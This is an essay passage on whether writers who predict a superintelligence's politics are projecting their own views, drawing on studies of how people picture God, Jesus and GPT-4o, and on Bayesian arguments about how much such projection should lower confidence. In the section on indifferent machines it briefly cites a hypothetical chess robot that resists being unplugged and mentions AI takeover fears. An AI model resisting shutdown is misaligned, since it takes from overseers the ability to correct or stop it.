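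This fits the authors who predict a superintelligence's politics, since most of them regard their doctrine as something they discovered rather than a matter of taste. But the writing task also gave one group new reasons for its own side and the other group new reasons for the opposite side, and these reasons, rather than how objective the choice seemed, may have caused the difference. If so, the result is more encouraging, because writing a few sentences in defence of a rival was enough to reduce the bias.

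Believing that the future is on your side may also make you less willing to work for it. Rogers and colleagues helped to send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses for a Democrat running for governor of Florida. Half the emails cited a poll with the Democrats narrowly ahead, and half cited one with them narrowly behind. The "ahead" emails brought in 145 donors and the "behind" emails 196. People who are sure that a superintelligence will discover their values might likewise do less to ensure that it has them. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because reading about a poll is quite different from believing that everyone will eventually see the truth.

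### God and Jesus

God is probably the closest thing to a superintelligence that psychologists have asked people about. Believers think God is far wiser than any human, and researchers can't check believers' claims about what God thinks. *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) reports seven studies of how people estimate God's beliefs.

In the first four studies, people gave their own views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, then estimated the views of God and of other people, including Bill Gates, George W. Bush and the average American. The participants were commuters at a Boston station, university students and national samples of adults. Their own views correlated more strongly with those they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people.

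Believers might have taken their opinions from their religion, which would produce the same correlation. Epley and colleagues therefore changed people's opinions and checked whether their estimates of God's opinion changed too, as Yong (2009) describes in *Creating God in one's own image*. In one study, 145 people read either a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, or the reverse. In another, 59 people wrote and performed a speech about the death penalty that either matched their own view or opposed it. Both tasks shifted people's opinions, and their estimates of God's opinion shifted in the same direction. Their estimates of other people's opinions didn't shift as consistently.

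In the last study, 17 people had their brains scanned while considering what they, God and the average American would think. A region associated with thinking about oneself was about as active when they considered God's views as when they considered their own, and less active for the average American. The sample is small, and the scans can't show whether people based their beliefs about God's views on their own views or the reverse. The persuasion studies are better evidence, although almost all the volunteers were American Christians.

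Epley and colleagues conclude that the views people attribute to God may direct them towards what they already believe. They don't rule out that these views guide people who are unsure what to think, according to the University of Chicago's announcement of the research.

But the people in the persuasion studies may have been reasoning correctly. Someone who believes that God is always right, and who becomes convinced that the death penalty is wrong, has to conclude that God opposes it. They don't have to conclude that the average American does, because the average American is often wrong. In the same way, anyone who thinks a superintelligence would find the truth should expect it to share their own views. An estimate that follows the author's own opinion is therefore not proof of bias, but it can't support that opinion either. If giving a speech is enough to change what people think God believes,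 they can't use their idea of God's beliefs to check independently whether the speech was right.

Believers can at least consult scripture. Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, examined how much difference this makes. They asked American Christians to place themselves, and Jesus if he were alive today, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). They compared 213 liberals with 261 conservatives:

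| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own views | 20.75 | 77.09 | 56.34 |
| Views attributed to Jesus | 26.98 | 72.82 | 45.84 |

The two groups differed nearly as much in the views they attributed to Jesus as in their own views. People's own views correlated with the ones they attributed to Jesus at 0.70 overall, and at 0.76 among those who identified strongly as Christians.

Both groups admitted that Jesus would disagree with them about some things. Liberals thought he would be more conservative than they were on abortion and gay marriage, and conservatives thought he would be more liberal than they were on taxing the rich and helping illegal immigrants. But they also differed about which of his teachings mattered most. Among liberals, 40.7% considered his teachings on fellowship and care for the poor more important than those on personal morality, and 9.1% thought the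 opposite. Among conservatives, the figures were 13.6% and 20.6%. (The rest considered them equally important.)

Writers on superintelligence also choose subjects on which they expect it to agree with them. Bitcoin advocates ask what the machine would think about money, and Posadas asked what advanced beings would think about class. Some of them might concede that the machine would disagree with them about religion or diet, but they rarely raise those subjects. Christians also have some reason to make concessions because they have the Gospels, whereas these writers have no statements from a superintelligence that could contradict them.

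Ross, Lelkes and Russell say their survey can't show what causes what. People may adjust their picture of Jesus to fit their politics, or their politics may come from the parts of his teaching that their church emphasises. The same uncertainty may apply to authors' views about AI. Gillis's anarchism and ideas about minds probably influenced each other, and even Gillis would find it difficult to say which came first.

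People's pictures of God also vary in more superficial ways. In *The faces of God in America*, Jackson, Hester and Gray (2018) repeatedly showed 511 American Christians two blurred faces and asked which looked more like God. The average of the faces young people chose looked younger than the average for old people. Conservatives' God looked more powerful and less loving than liberals' God. The paper quotes Xenophanes, who wrote in the sixth century BC that horses would draw their gods as horses if they had hands. The results don't fit his theory perfectly, since women and men pictured an equally masculine God.

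### Chatbots and other intelligent machines

Researchers can test people's beliefs about existing AI systems by asking the systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 Americans make nine economic choices, such as how much to bet on a gamble or how much money to give a stranger. The participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen on average when making the same choices for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

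He and colleagues describe a person's prediction with this formula:

prediction = ρa + (1 − ρ)ā + rb

Here a is the person's own choice, ā is the average human choice, and b is the difference between the AI's choice and the human average. The number r is the share of that difference that people anticipate, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The number ρ measures self-projection. If ρ is 0, people's own choices don't affect their predictions. If it is 1, a person who would give away ten more tokens than another person also makes a prediction for the AI that is ten tokens higher.

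In one task, people had 100 tokens and could give some to a stranger. They gave 27.3 on average, and GPT-4o gave 48.9, so b was 21.6. The estimates were 0.35 for ρ and 0.20 for r. According to the formula, someone who would give nothing predicts that GPT-4o will give about 22 tokens, while someone who would give 50 predicts about 40, even though GPT-4o's average is the same in both cases.

Across the nine tasks, ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and r never exceeded about 0.20. The pattern also appeared in a task people hadn't done themselves, so they weren't simply repeating remembered answers. Those who had been generous with 100 or 300 tokens predicted that the AI would be generous with 200. More frequent users of AI showed no clear reduction in self-projection and didn't predict more accurately.

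He and colleagues later asked 300 other people to predict human choices instead. On average, self-projection onto the AI was 0.87 times as strong as projection onto humans, even though a stranger is much more like the person predicting than a chatbot is. A newer model might behave more as people expect, which would change how much r matters, but He and colleagues think that self-projection will last. If people with different preferences each expect the same machine to share theirs, they can't all be right.

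Still, GPT-4o had instructions to act for a user, and participants may reasonably have thought that a good assistant would do what they would want. The tasks also weren't political, and a person can expect a chatbot to share their taste for gambling without expecting it to share their views on property.

Judgements of moral character bear more directly on the question. Myers and Everett found that participants rated a more intelligent AI as more moral. They asked whether people expect such an AI only to understand morality better, or also to care more about it. Three of their nine preregistered studies, which had 3,895 participants in all, mostly in Britain, separated understanding from caring. Participants in these three were told to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and then rated how much an AI or a man called Tom would want to avoid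 harm, help others and be fair.

In one of these studies, 353 people read about an AI or a man with either very high or very low intelligence. After excluding the variation explained by other factors, the level of intelligence accounted for 16% of the variation in ratings of moral motivation (a partial eta squared of 0.16) and 50% in ratings of moral understanding.

In another study, 362 people rated the AI or Tom before and after a breakthrough that made them vastly more intelligent. The effect size, d, is the average change in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. For moral motivation, d was 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. When Myers and Everett asked a further 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change each character, d was 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for Tom. People clearly expect intelligence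 to make a machine kinder, but it is less clear that they expect a larger effect on machines than on humans.

This expectation supplies the step from knowing what is right to doing it, but it may not be projection. The studies didn't compare the AI's supposed morality with each participant's own. Participants might have assumed that responsible developers would make the AI ethical, although Myers and Everett find this hard to reconcile with a breakthrough that changed only its intelligence. In the last of the three studies, participants expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

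### An experiment on the authors

None of these studies tested experts' arguments about a superintelligence's politics. Someone who has spent months on an essay may project much less than a survey volunteer who answers in a few seconds, or may project just as much and only be better at defending a first impression.

The essays are a poor test of projection because people who expect a superintelligence to agree with them have an exciting thesis to publish, while people who have no idea what it would think usually write nothing. The published predictions would therefore look self-serving even if few people projected. There are also clear exceptions, such as Guthmann and Caplan, who don't count on a machine to share their views.

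A proper experiment could recruit 300 economists, 300 philosophers and 300 AI researchers, with a wide range of politics in each group. With 300 people, He and colleagues could usually estimate ρ to within about 0.12, which would be precise enough to detect projection of the size they found.

Each expert would answer 20 political questions, ten about facts and ten about basic values, and say how confident they were. They would also predict the answers of the average citizen, of a panel of specialists after ten years of study, and of a superintelligence. Half the experts would make these predictions before giving their own views. Researchers could then estimate ρ for each of the three. If ρ were higher for the superintelligence than for the specialists, experts would be projecting their own views onto the superintelligence, much as Epley's volunteers projected theirs onto God.

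The questions about values would be the most informative. Moral realists can consistently predict that the machine will share their values, because they think there is a moral truth for it to find. If experts who deny that there are moral truths made the same prediction about their own values, and couldn't name another cause, projection would be the likely explanation.

A second part would test how experts judge arguments. All of them would read the same invented account of how a company trained an advanced AI, but half would get a version concluding that the AI will favour private ownership, and half a version concluding that it will favour public ownership. The reasoning would support both conclusions equally badly, and each expert would list its flaws. If free-marketeers found four flaws in the public-ownership version and only one in the private-ownership version, and socialists did the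 reverse, then expertise would not have stopped either group from judging the reasoning by its conclusion.

Researchers could measure ρ even though nobody could check the predictions about a superintelligence, because ρ depends only on how predictions vary with the predictor's own views. They could also ask the experts to predict how the next major language model will answer the same 20 questions, and score those predictions a few months later. Experts who projected their own views onto that model and were wrong would have good reason to doubt their predictions about its successors.

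### What a debunking argument can show

Even if the experiment found strong projection, the arguments could still be right. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but later experiments showed that benzene does have a ring structure.

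Learning where a belief came from can still remove a reason for holding it. If I think it's noon because a clock shows noon, and then learn that the clock stopped last week, it may still be noon, but I no longer have a reason to think so. If I've also seen the sun overhead, the stopped clock hardly matters. So how much an author's projection weakens an argument depends on how much the argument relies on the author's sense of what a wise mind would think.

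The strength of Murphy's argument depends very little on whether Murphy was projecting. Whether a machine gains more from trading with people than from replacing them is a question about costs, and the answer is the same whatever the politics of the person asking. Judging Maximoon's one-line claim about Bitcoin depends almost completely on whether it is projection, because the claim gives the reader nothing else to examine.

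Projection can also be a reasonable way to guess. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the false-consensus effect needn't be false at all, because your own opinion is a piece of evidence about what people think. Suppose you have no idea how common a view is, so that every percentage from 0 to 100 seems equally likely. If you then learn that k out of n randomly chosen people hold the view, the best estimate of how common it is works out as

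(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If the only person whose view you know is yourself, n is 1, and your estimate of the share of people who hold that view should be 67% if you hold it and 33% if you don't. These figures are close to the 69% and 29% that people guessed about detergent.

But the difference should almost disappear once people learn what many others think. Suppose one person holds a view and another rejects it, and both hear the opinions of 100 others, 40 of whom hold it. Counting their own opinions as well, the first should now estimate that 41% of people hold the view, and the second 40%. If they still guess 67% and 33%, they are giving their own opinions far too much weight.

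Dawes's defence also assumes that you and the mind you're guessing about come from the same population, which may not be true of a superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it forms its politics roughly as a random human does, and an 80% chance that your own politics tells you nothing about its views, so that you would give even odds on a yes-or-no question. The chance that it agrees with you is then 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 53%. That is only about 3 points above even odds, and your opponent gets the same 53% for the opposite view.

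A developer might reasonably reply that 20% is too low, because language models learn from human writing. But if a machine's politics comes from what millions of people wrote and how a company trained it, one person's opinion is less useful, because researchers can study the text and the training directly.

### Projecting an indifferent machine

People who expect a superintelligence to care nothing for humans have also been accused of projection. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that fears of AI takeover project a domineering male mentality onto intelligence. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more political version of the argument in 2017, suggesting that Silicon Valley imagines a ruthless maximiser because its own companies behave that way. People whose job is to write programs that maximise a number might also find it natural to think of a mind as doing the same.

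The experiments on projection support this charge less well than the one against Murphy or Hayes. In those experiments, people expected others to share their own views, but people who worry about a paperclip maximiser don't want the world turned into paperclips. Their argument also doesn't require the machine to resemble a tyrant. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being unplugged only because it can't play chess while unplugged.

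People could still project a way of thinking without projecting their values. The idea of a machine that pursues one fixed final goal with perfect consistency may come partly from the way economists and programmers think. Gillis and Heylighen both give reasons to doubt that idea, and their reasons are stronger objections to it than any remark about Silicon Valley. Pessimists may also be motivated by the flattering thought that they are helping to prevent the end of the world, which is similar to the appeal of believing one has discovered the politics of the future.

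People who accuse others of projection should also be a little wary of the charge. The third assumption of naive realism is that people who disagree with me must be uninformed, irrational or biased, and "you are only projecting" is an easy way to say this. If both sides were projecting, it would be a mistake to assume by default that the machine would be indifferent. We would know less about what it would want, and would have to look at how its developers were building it.

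### When projection should lower confidence

A confident believer should expect some agreement from a machine that is good at finding the truth. Suppose an author gives a factual claim a probability p of being true, and thinks that the machine would judge such claims correctly with probability q, whether they are true or false. The chance that it agrees with the author is then

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

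An author who is 80% sure that hard-money economics is correct, and who trusts a superintelligence to be right 95% of the time, should put the chance that it would agree at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77%. By this calculation, when an author is more than 50% sure of a claim, the chance of agreement can't be higher than the author's own confidence, however accurate the machine is. An author who is 80% sure of hard-money economics but 95% sure that a superintelligence would accept it therefore needs a reason for the difference. A good one might be that developers are likely to train the machine on hard-money economics. Without such a reason, the extra 15 points are probably projection, and the author should give them up.

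The 77% also gives the author no reason to be surer of the claim, because it is calculated from the author's own 80%. Someone who starts at 50% gets 50% from the same formula.

To judge how much an author's prediction is worth as evidence, readers should ask how likely the author was to make it if it were false. Suppose a committed partisan has a 95% chance of predicting that a superintelligence will share their politics if it will, and a 90% chance if it won't. A reader who began at 50% should move only to about 51% on hearing the prediction. If the 90% were 20% instead, the same reader should move to about 83%. The first case seems closer to the truth, because able people hold opposing political views and can make opposing predictions with equal confidence.

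These figures apply to the prediction alone, and a reader who can follow the author's reasoning should judge that reasoning separately. For example, learning that Hayes projects would be a reason to look harder at the steps that seem to rely on what feels obvious to Hayes, but not to doubt that a government can block a bank payment. One such step is the idea that an AI would think of electricity as people think of food.

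Before they publish, authors can apply the same check to themselves by writing the best case they can that the machine would adopt a rival's politics, as the phone owners did for the other operating system, and then reconsidering their own prediction. If their confidence falls from 90% to 60% without any new facts about AI, the extra 30 points probably came from having thought about only one side.
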